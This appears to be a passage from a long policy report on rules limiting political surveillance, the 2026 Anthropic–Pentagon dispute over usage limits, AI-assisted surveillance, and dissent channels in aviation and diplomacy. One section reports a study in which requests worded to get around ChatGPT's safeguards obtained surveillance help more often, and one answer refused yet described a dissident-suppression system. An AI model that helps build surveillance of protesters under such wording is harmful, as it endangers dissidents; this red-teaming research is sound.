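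In 1976, Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that barred FBI agents from opening a full domestic security investigation without specific facts suggesting that a person or group was or might be involved in violence that broke federal law. Open domestic security cases fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to about 600 by the autumn of 1976, though much of the fall came before the guidelines took effect. Levi's rules would have kept the FBI from investigating the rent organisers. But Congress never made the rules law, so later attorneys general could rewrite them. A 2008 revision let agents open an "assessment" without any factual sign of a crime and read public posts during it.

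The Privacy Act of 1974 is a statute, so an attorney general can't rewrite it. It forbids federal agencies to keep a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person agrees to it, or it is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". A ranking of political organisers is such a record, and a federal housing agency would find it hard to justify keeping one. But the FBI could use the law enforcement exception, and its own guidelines largely determine which investigations are authorised.

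The Privacy Act doesn't apply to city police. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it excludes the foreign students whose accounts the State Department planned to review. Courts disagree about how long the Act's law enforcement exception lasts. In 2019 one federal appeals court ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo about Eric Garris, who edited the website Antiwar.com, because the FBI no longer had a law enforcement reason to keep it. Another appeals court had ruled in 1996 that an agency may keep a record if it had a good reason to create it.

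The exception will matter in disputes over current federal monitoring, such as the undercover operation that targeted groups protesting against an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis (Associated Press, *Documents show federal surveillance operation in Minnesota targeted progressive groups, unions*, 2026).

### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban could apply to a list like Chicago's if officers relied on the score alone. It generally would not apply to maps like PredPol's, because they make predictions about places.

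Another ban, which took effect the same day, stops police from using live face recognition in public places. It has three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in serious crimes listed in the law. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Police can still run face recognition on recorded footage under looser rules.

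The difference between live and recorded footage has already caused a dispute. In 2025 Hungary allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at a banned Pride march, although attending was only a minor offence. Civil liberties groups argued that this violated the Act, partly because matching camera images quickly enough amounts to live recognition.

Neither ban covers the ranking, which estimates influence from text and doesn't predict crime or use faces. The Act also bans systems that work out political opinions from biometric data such as faces, but not from posts. Its ban on social scoring might apply if officials used the ranking to treat organisers unfairly, for example by denying them housing, but it wouldn't stop anybody from making the ranking.

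If police used the software to profile people while investigating crimes, it would probably count as "high-risk". Police would then need human oversight and records of how the system worked. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The proposal left the bans on crime prediction and live face recognition in place. Since August 2025, companies have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking a ban, but each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities.

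The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service could rank organisers or scan their faces at a march without violating it. Other laws still apply. EU data protection law, for instance, allows police to process information about political opinions only when strictly necessary.

### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Convention on Human Rights covers more than the AI Act because it protects private life and free expression regardless of the technology a government uses. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison. The figure held a banner about the charges. Police found pictures of this on the messaging service Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give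 notice of a one-person demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

Glukhin couldn't prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record it. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that they had from how quickly they found him and the lack of any other explanation. In July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It found no pressing need to use such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody. Defendants would be worse off in countries whose courts are less willing to draw that inference. Privacy International wants defendants to have a right to know how the authorities gathered the evidence against them.

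The judges treated the information about Glukhin's protest as sensitive because it revealed his political opinions, even though the pictures were public. That reasoning should help the rent organisers. So should *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), which concerned a police database on extremism that recorded the protests a peace activist in his nineties had attended. The court accepted that police had grounds to collect the information, since some members of a group he protested with had been violent. But it ruled that they had no good reason to keep it.

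Glukhin waited nearly four years for his ruling. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, in 2022, so the judgment was unlikely to change how Moscow's police behave.

The laws differ in how they would treat a ranking of lawful organisers:

| Rule | Does it cover the ranking? | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Handschu guidelines | Partly, for New York's police | Opening investigations and keeping files |
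| Levi's 1976 guidelines | Yes, for the FBI, but later versions are weaker | Opening investigations, and so collection |
| Privacy Act | Yes, for federal agencies, unless it belongs to authorised law enforcement | Collecting, keeping and using records |
| AI Act, crime prediction | No, unless the software also predicts crime | Analysis |
| AI Act, live face recognition | No, unless police look for the organisers with cameras | Collecting and matching faces |
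| European Convention, after *Glukhin* | Probably | Collection, analysis and use, usually years later |

### Whether strict rules cause missed threats

Police who have to wait for signs of a crime may start too late, as the NYPD argued in 2003. The best evidence that rules can cause such delays comes from the weeks before the September 11 attacks. An FBI agent in New York asked to help search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda who had entered the United States. Headquarters refused because the agent worked on criminal cases and the search was an intelligence matter. The agent replied that "someday someone will die". Al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission concluded that officials had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could lawfully have joined the search.

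That failure is a strong argument for simple rules and for letting investigators share what they know, but a weaker one against requiring a factual basis, because the government already had specific information about al-Mihdhar.

Broad monitoring hasn't found many threats either. Congress's auditors examined the FBI's domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, before Levi's guidelines. They estimated that 1.3 per cent led to a conviction and that about 2 per cent gave agents advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. A New York Police Department unit mapped Muslim neighbourhoods and recorded where people ate, prayed and talked about politics. Thomas Galati, who commanded the department's intelligence division, testified in 2012 that he had not made a lead from any conversation recorded in the unit's reports since he arrived in 2006. The department disbanded the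 unit in 2014.

The inspector general found nothing in the sampled files to suggest that obeying the rules would have hindered counterterrorism. But those files covered only cases that police had opened, so they can't show whether officers ignored a real threat because they thought they had too little evidence to investigate. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

The rules that police most often broke in New York would have taken little effort to follow. Renewing an investigation on time takes a reminder and a form. The department introduced automatic alerts in July 2016, and the civilian representative found no late renewals in the year to February 2025. In an emergency, officers may act first and get approval afterwards. The rule most likely to delay a real investigation is the requirement of a factual basis, and the auditors found that police had met it in every case they checked.

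## AI companies as suppliers and users of surveillance

The police analyst who wants to rank rent organisers would probably use a commercial language model, and the company that supplies it can set its own conditions. In 2026 the American government tried to bar one such company from all federal and defence work after the company refused to drop two conditions.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could select and attack targets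 by itself.

Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or consider using an emergency law to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security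 or essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that depended on them up to six months to comply. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

### What the courts decided

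Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found this hard to believe, partly because Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

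In the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample reason to see a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, so the Pentagon couldn't be sure that Claude would work when needed.

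The results differ partly because the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The judges also disagreed about free speech. Katsas thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin thought it had punished Anthropic for criticism.

Katsas gives a good explanation for why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it works less well for the wider ban that Lin considered. A dispute over military contract terms gives the federal housing finance regulator no reason to stop using a chatbot. Some of the evidence of unreliability was also weak. Lin found that the health agency whose requests Claude had refused was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when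 an Anthropic executive made a remark to another contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company didn't object.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major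 cases.

### Whether a supplier should set the limits

Trump and Hegseth argued that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the military operates. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, which nobody would want an officer to have to do in an emergency.

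The limits were also vague. A senior official complained of "considerable gray area" and said negotiating over the limits was unworkable, according to an Axios report quoted by Scientific American. The magazine also quotes Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, who thinks asking an AI to look at any mass collection of data is mass surveillance by definition. On that definition, Anthropic's rule would prohibit a lot of work the Pentagon considers routine.

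But "lawful" is vague too. *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it* (Gorski and Toomey, 2026) points out that the executive branch often decides in secret what the law allows, and that federal agencies already consider it lawful to buy Americans' private data. If an agency bought phone location records and asked Claude to list everyone who had attended three protests, the agency might consider this lawful use even though Anthropic would probably consider it mass surveillance.

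Gorski and Toomey, lawyers at the ACLU, want Congress to set the limits. This would be better than leaving them to Anthropic, because a law would bind every supplier and voters could hold the legislators who wrote it responsible. A company can abandon its limits at any time, and Anthropic had already offered to drop most of them. Still, a company that refuses to sell something isn't making public policy, since the Pentagon remained free to buy from a company with fewer objections.

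### What the companies' rules allow

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. The document covers the models Anthropic offers to the general public, but the company trains some specialised models differently. In 2025, OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, listed persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibited social scoring and some kinds of profiling, but allowed national security and intelligence work with OpenAI's approval. Google promised in 2018 not to build surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, but dropped the promise in February 2025.

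The exceptions mostly favour governments, which have the most power to suppress dissent. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The remaining surveillance limit covers only *mass* surveillance of *Americans*, so it might not protect a foreign dissident or a single American organiser an agency chose to monitor.

Anthropic is also much less able to enforce its rules on the Pentagon than on the public. On the commercial version of Claude, automated safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it. The government version only records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the requests. Lin found that the limits in the Pentagon's terms were purely contractual. If an official broke them, Anthropic would probably find out only from a leak or a news story.

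### How well the rules work

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that it attributed to China and called the operation "Peer Review". The operators had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations, as Hussain recounts in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026). They also used it to translate protest announcements and write sales pitches that described sending the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. The pitches make the tool's purpose clear, but they are weak evidence of what it could do or who bought it.

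Anthropic has found similar customers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran had used Claude for surveillance. A consultant working for Mali's security authorities used it to create a system that collected data from the country's mobile operators. The companies can't report how many such customers they missed.

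Hussain's study tested how ChatGPT responded to requests for help with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent 110 requests through the free public website and read every answer. Half the requests were in plain language, and half were worded to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 per cent) and 40 of the 55 disguised ones (73 per cent). It helped most often with systems that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12 requests), followed by physical systems such as camera networks (12 of 15), and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). In one answer, it declined to help suppress dissidents but then described how a system for doing so would work.

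These percentages don't show how often ChatGPT would help a typical person who asked. The researchers adjusted their requests after seeing early answers and usually sent each final version once. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model the website uses, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Many of the requests also had ordinary uses, such as checking whether delivery drivers were tired. The study didn't measure how much the answers would add to what a competent programmer already knows.

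AI companies struggle to recognize surveillance work largely because it overlaps with ordinary work. A plan for cameras in a shopping centre would need few changes to cover a public square. The Peer Review operators needed help fixing their code, and such a request may look the same whatever the program is for. A company is more likely to notice the purpose if it reviews everything an account does over several weeks, but that means monitoring its own customers.

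### Anthropic's own monitoring of activists

In September 2026 The American Prospect published Daniel Boguslaw's investigation into Anthropic's security staff, *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*. Boguslaw (2026) writes that the company was building an extensive system to track people who oppose the rapid development of AI. Anthropic didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

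A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed terrorism, crime and activism among the threats to "identify, assess, track, and investigate". In a 2025 podcast, two Anthropic security managers discussed Samdesk, a company that supplies them with alerts. Samdesk had given them about an hour's warning that a protest would start earlier than planned, so they took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. One manager said he wanted to move towards "predictive and preventative" work. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" through a process for people of interest. Its security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents that it reported to police.

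Anthropic has some reason to worry. It reported a man to San Francisco police after he told Claude he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The man later told The San Francisco Standard that he was joking, but no security team could safely assume that. Boguslaw criticises Anthropic for then refusing to show police the messages. The refusal may protect other customers' conversations from casual police requests, but it also meant police had to rely on Anthropic's description of what the man wrote.

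Boguslaw's headline goes further than his evidence. Avoiding a protest doesn't stop anyone from protesting, and none of his examples shows Anthropic reporting a peaceful critic to the police or interfering with a campaign. But the advertisement lists activism alongside terrorism, much as Philadelphia's analysts treated protests against data centres as a sign of extremism. Staff who track "concerning behavior" must decide what counts as concerning, and they work for the company the activists are criticising. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert who expects AI companies to report too many people to the police as public hostility towards the companies grows.

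The Handschu guidelines and the Privacy Act restrict government bodies, so an American activist can't use either to challenge a company's list. Anthropic could reduce the danger by recording only threats and the time and place of protests, deleting names after a fixed period, and letting an outsider inspect the files.

### What a refusal achieves

Hegseth had other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Suppose a government approaches five suppliers, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. All five will refuse only 33 per cent of the time. If the government punishes the first supplier for refusing, and each of the other four then has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, all four will refuse only 6 per cent of the time.

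AI companies can't completely deny people the use of AI for many kinds of surveillance, because anybody can download and run open-weight models. Their developers can't see what users are doing or close their accounts. OpenAI's investigators believed the Peer Review tool ran on a version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, so the ban took away the operators' coding assistant but probably not their tool. Sorting posts by political opinion also doesn't require the best model available. Hussain cites research showing that GPT-3, released in 2020, could already be used to build accurate text classifiers from a few examples.

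A refusal can still cause delay and expense. The consultant in Mali would have to find another model or hire programmers. A supplier of classified systems is harder to replace, since the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a top-secret clearance. But Hegseth allowed only six months for the transition, so he evidently didn't expect a long delay. Nobody has measured how much delay such refusals or bans cause.

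The refusal was expensive for Anthropic too. The company told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could bear that risk partly because the government still wanted its technology. By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. A smaller company with one large government customer might not survive the same treatment.

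The clearest result so far of Anthropic's open refusal and lawsuit is that the public can read the emails in which the company and officials argued about surveillance of Americans. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But in his risk assessment, Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the danger, and the appeals court upheld one of the two designations. Another supplier with the same objection might reasonably decide to keep it private.

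## Channels that bring disagreement to decision-makers

People who won't object in public may still speak up in private if doing so is safe and their message reaches someone who can act on it. The best-documented channel of this kind collects safety warnings in American aviation, and was set up because an earlier warning had reached too few people.

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake at the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates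 American aviation, pays for the system. But pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which can't punish them, to run it.

### How a report leads to a correction

In April 2026 a flight dispatcher noticed that planning software called Flightkeys was showing pilots erroneous notices. Such notices warn of hazards like a closed runway. The dispatcher couldn't find the same notices on the government's website and reported the problem to NASA.

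Every ASRS form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may telephone the sender with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt, removes other identifying details and destroys the original. On 20 July NASA sent Flightkeys an alert, with copies to the FAA, pilots' unions and airline associations. NASA's *Flightkeys Program Anomalies* (2026) identifies the sender only as a dispatcher and gives the month of the problem but not the day. NASA told Flightkeys that it couldn't judge the report's accuracy and left the company to investigate.

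NASA has no authority to correct anything itself, so the result depends on whoever receives the alert. In 2023 it sent an alert about Gipper, a radio beacon near which aircraft circle while they wait. The FAA found that the controllers' chart and another chart showed different directions for the circle, and replied that it should have the charts corrected by 5 October. After another alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

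Senders also get some protection from punishment. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) bars the agency from using a report as evidence against anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the sender broke the rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to crash investigators, with the names still attached. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

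NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) records that the system received 11,992 reports in June 2026 and issued 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports. Researchers and regulators can use many of the reports that don't lead to alerts. For example, reports helped shape the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

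NASA once published a count of what changed. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, reported that in the first quarter of operation NASA issued 130 alerts and received 108 replies, and action was under way on 70. The monthly tables in NASA's newsletter now count reports and alerts but not corrections.

### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the Aviation Safety Reporting System database contained 33 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport since 1988. In the most recent, from April 2024, a pilot described flying about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers hadn't mentioned. The pilot suggested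 keeping landing aircraft further from helicopters over the river.

Reports that came in less than once a year were easy to overlook among more than two million. But the FAA also had radar data, which showed 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. National monitoring combined all the traffic at Reagan National Airport, so it hadn't singled the airport out. Pilots near the airport received cockpit instructions to avoid another aircraft 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which made the airport look safer than average.

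People had also raised the danger openly. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA didn't act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators. A former safety specialist at the control tower told investigators that managers discouraged reporting because it made the tower "look bad", and that she faced retaliation for raising concerns. This is one person's account, and a manager at the tower called its safety culture "robust".

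The FAA permanently closed the relevant stretch of helicopter route within two months of the crash, so it could have done this earlier. Correcting the Gipper charts didn't require anyone to give up anything, but closing a route inconveniences the people who fly it, and spacing aircraft further apart reduces how many can land. The NTSB blamed the collision partly on the practice of relying on pilots to see and avoid one another, which kept traffic moving.

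A controller near Teterboro airport in New Jersey described a similar frustration in a report that NASA reprinted in August 2026. Small aircraft are not legally required to talk to controllers when they cross the path of jets landing there. "I am begging, absolutely begging someone" to review the approach, the controller wrote, adding that colleagues had complained for years.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

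American diplomats can send objections to policy itself to the State Department's leaders through the Dissent Channel. Secretary of State William Rogers created it in 1971, a year after about 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia and President Nixon wanted them fired. The historian Hannah Gurman argues in *The Other Plumbers Unit* (2011) that officials also wanted to use the channel to contain dissent and prevent leaks.

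| | ASRS | Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the message | NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation | The Secretary of State's policy planning staff |
| Whether the decision-makers learn who sent it | No, except for crimes and accidents | Yes |
| Duty to reply | None, though the sender gets a receipt | A reply on the substance, normally within 30 to 60 working days |
| Protection | No use in enforcement, and a limited waiver of penalties | A departmental ban on reprisals |
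| What the public sees | Selected reports without names, and counts of alerts | Usually nothing until somebody leaks or declassifies a cable |

Archer Blood, the US consul general in what is now Dhaka, Bangladesh, sent the first famous dissent cable in April 1971. He and 20 colleagues condemned the US government's silence while the Pakistani army massacred civilians. President Nixon kept supporting Pakistan, and Blood lost his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats urged military strikes on the Syrian government. Their memo leaked, but President Obama didn't order the strikes. In 2017, about 1,000 people signed a cable against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

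A cable from Kabul came closer to success. On 13 July 2021, 23 diplomats warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. The next day, the Biden administration announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans, but it had already been planning them. Kabul fell on 15 August. The State Department later resisted giving Congress the cable because publicity might discourage future dissenters. That is a reasonable concern, but secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether leaders ignored a good warning.

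The public record contains few clear cases of a cable changing policy. This may understate the channel's influence, because diplomats have no reason to leak advice that the department takes.

The channel's recent record is discouraging. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that ten officers won an award for a cable opposing the dismantling of the foreign aid agency USAID. The agency closed anyway, and one of the officers told the journal that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the cable existed. The channel still exists on paper, and rules that the State Department (2026) revised in January continue to exempt its messages from the review that applies to employees' public statements. The channel covers only policy, so employees who object to how managers treat their staff need another route.

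The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, surveyed more than 2,100 of its members in 2025 for *At the Breaking Point*. Nearly a third had reconsidered their career plans, and fear of retaliation was among the reasons. John Dinkelman, the union's president, told Lawfare that such fear would "close people down". The senior ranks fell from about 1,200 in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership* (Heckman, 2026) reports that about 97 per cent of respondents to a later union survey said morale had declined. These figures don't measure how often diplomats still use the channel, but those who have left can no longer use it.

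Officials may have suppressed ordinary reporting too. CLG News' *U.S. Diplomat Suppressed and Altered Reports Critical of Israel* (2026) reproduces part of a New York Times investigation into the American embassy in Jerusalem. Three officials told the newspaper that in March 2026 an ambassador's aide blocked an urgent memo about Israeli settlements before it reached Washington. If they are right, the aide treated the memo much as Mielke's deputy had treated Kleine's economic study in East Germany.

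### Why technical faults are easier to report

Pilots and regulators both want aircraft to land safely, and anyone can settle an argument about a chart by looking at it, so it hardly matters who sent the report. But a diplomat who calls a war a mistake is making a judgement, and readers will want to know what that person has seen and how many colleagues agree. The diplomat may also be objecting to the goal itself, which is double-loop criticism in Argyris's sense. A Secretary of State can fulfil the duty to reply to such dissent by explaining the existing policy again.

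Some policy objections contain checkable claims, such as the Kabul diplomats' prediction of a rapid collapse. An independent office could record such forecasts with their dates, compare them with what happened, and publish the results once secrecy no longer mattered. The department would then have some evidence about whose warnings to take seriously next time.

### Protection for staff at AI companies

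Employees of AI companies may know about dangers that outsiders cannot see. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees for reporting dangers or violations of the law. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising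 from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on what it has done to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

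California's SB 53 would give little help to an engineer who discovered that a police force was using their company's model to rank peaceful protesters, because nobody would die as a result. Other California laws protect employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a crime or other violation, but the ranking might be legal, and these laws don't protect employees who report something lawful because they think it is wrong. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

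From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of employees' reports, without names. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the people who have used the law. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have protected staff who report violations of the AI Act.

### Using early detection to listen

Beijing's 12345 hotline is meant to find discontent early and fix its causes. Residents call about matters such as broken heating, and operators send each complaint to a neighbourhood office, which must contact the caller. Since 2019 the city has ranked these offices by how many callers they reach, how many problems they solve and how satisfied the callers are. In 2023 the hotline handled about 21 million requests, and the city reported that more than 95 per cent were resolved.

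The city also uses the calls to find faults in its own rules. Each month it picks a common complaint, such as some flat owners' trouble getting title deeds, and tells departments to deal with the cause. This is much better than sending police to visit the flat owners. However, officials have the phone numbers of the callers who rate them, and can raise a score either by fixing a caller's heating or by pleading with the caller. It would also be risky for a resident to use the hotline to question the party's right to rule.

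Chinese officials seem to respond to complaints partly because they want to avoid protests and trouble with their superiors. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) describes an experiment that sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 county governments. About a third responded, and counties responded considerably more often when the writer threatened to organise other people or to complain to higher officials. The hotline keeps up the pressure from above, because the city's leaders can see the rankings. But if surveillance makes protest impossible, officials lose one of their reasons to listen, so the hopeful view of early detection depends partly on people remaining able to protest.

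Taiwan has tried to find points of agreement in public arguments. Polis, an open-source program, lets people submit short statements and vote on other people's, but not reply to them. It groups participants who vote alike, and can then score each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees, with a small adjustment for statements with few votes:

*score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …*

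Like Community Notes, Polis rewards agreement across camps. It scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that supports it. Suppose one group has 900 members and another has 100. A statement supported by everyone in the first group and 10 per cent of the second has 91 per cent support overall but scores only 0.1, while a statement supported by 70 per cent of each group scores 0.49. Unlike Community Notes, Polis also displays the groups and what each believes, so a minority's objection stays visible.

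In 2015 the civic project vTaiwan used Polis to discuss Uber. Supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on points such as the need for proper insurance, and the government used these in its rules for app-based taxis. Uber resisted tighter regulation and suspended its service for two months in 2017. According to the organisers, 26 issues had been discussed through vTaiwan by 2018, and about 80 per cent had led to government action. But the government had no duty to respond, as Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped start the project, complained. vTaiwan later became much less active. On Taiwan's official petition site, however, a ministry must answer any petition with 5,000 signatures.

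An argument that only one person has thought of will score badly on Polis. *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on the blog Schneier on Security, proposes using AI to find such arguments. Agencies already use software to group and summarise similar comments. Schneier and Sanders suggest also searching for comments that fit none of the groups and giving those to officials to read in full. The essay reports no test results. Some unusual comments will be nonsense, and lobbyists could use chatbots to write unusual ones.

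The models may also miss unfamiliar views. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels quotes the political theorist Hélène Landemore on an Economist comparison of 25 AI models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The comparison found that the models tended to express a narrower range of moral views than people do. An agency could test for this by hiding a few real but rare objections among thousands of ordinary comments and counting how many the models find.

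Finding an argument achieves little if officials can ignore it. American agencies have a legal duty to respond to significant public comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The commission repealed the rules, but in 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that it hadn't properly considered public safety, which Santa Clara County in California and others had raised, and ordered it to do so. Because of the duty to respond, the commission had to consider a serious objection despite the millions of fake comments, but it was free to keep its decision, and it did.

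### Keeping senders anonymous

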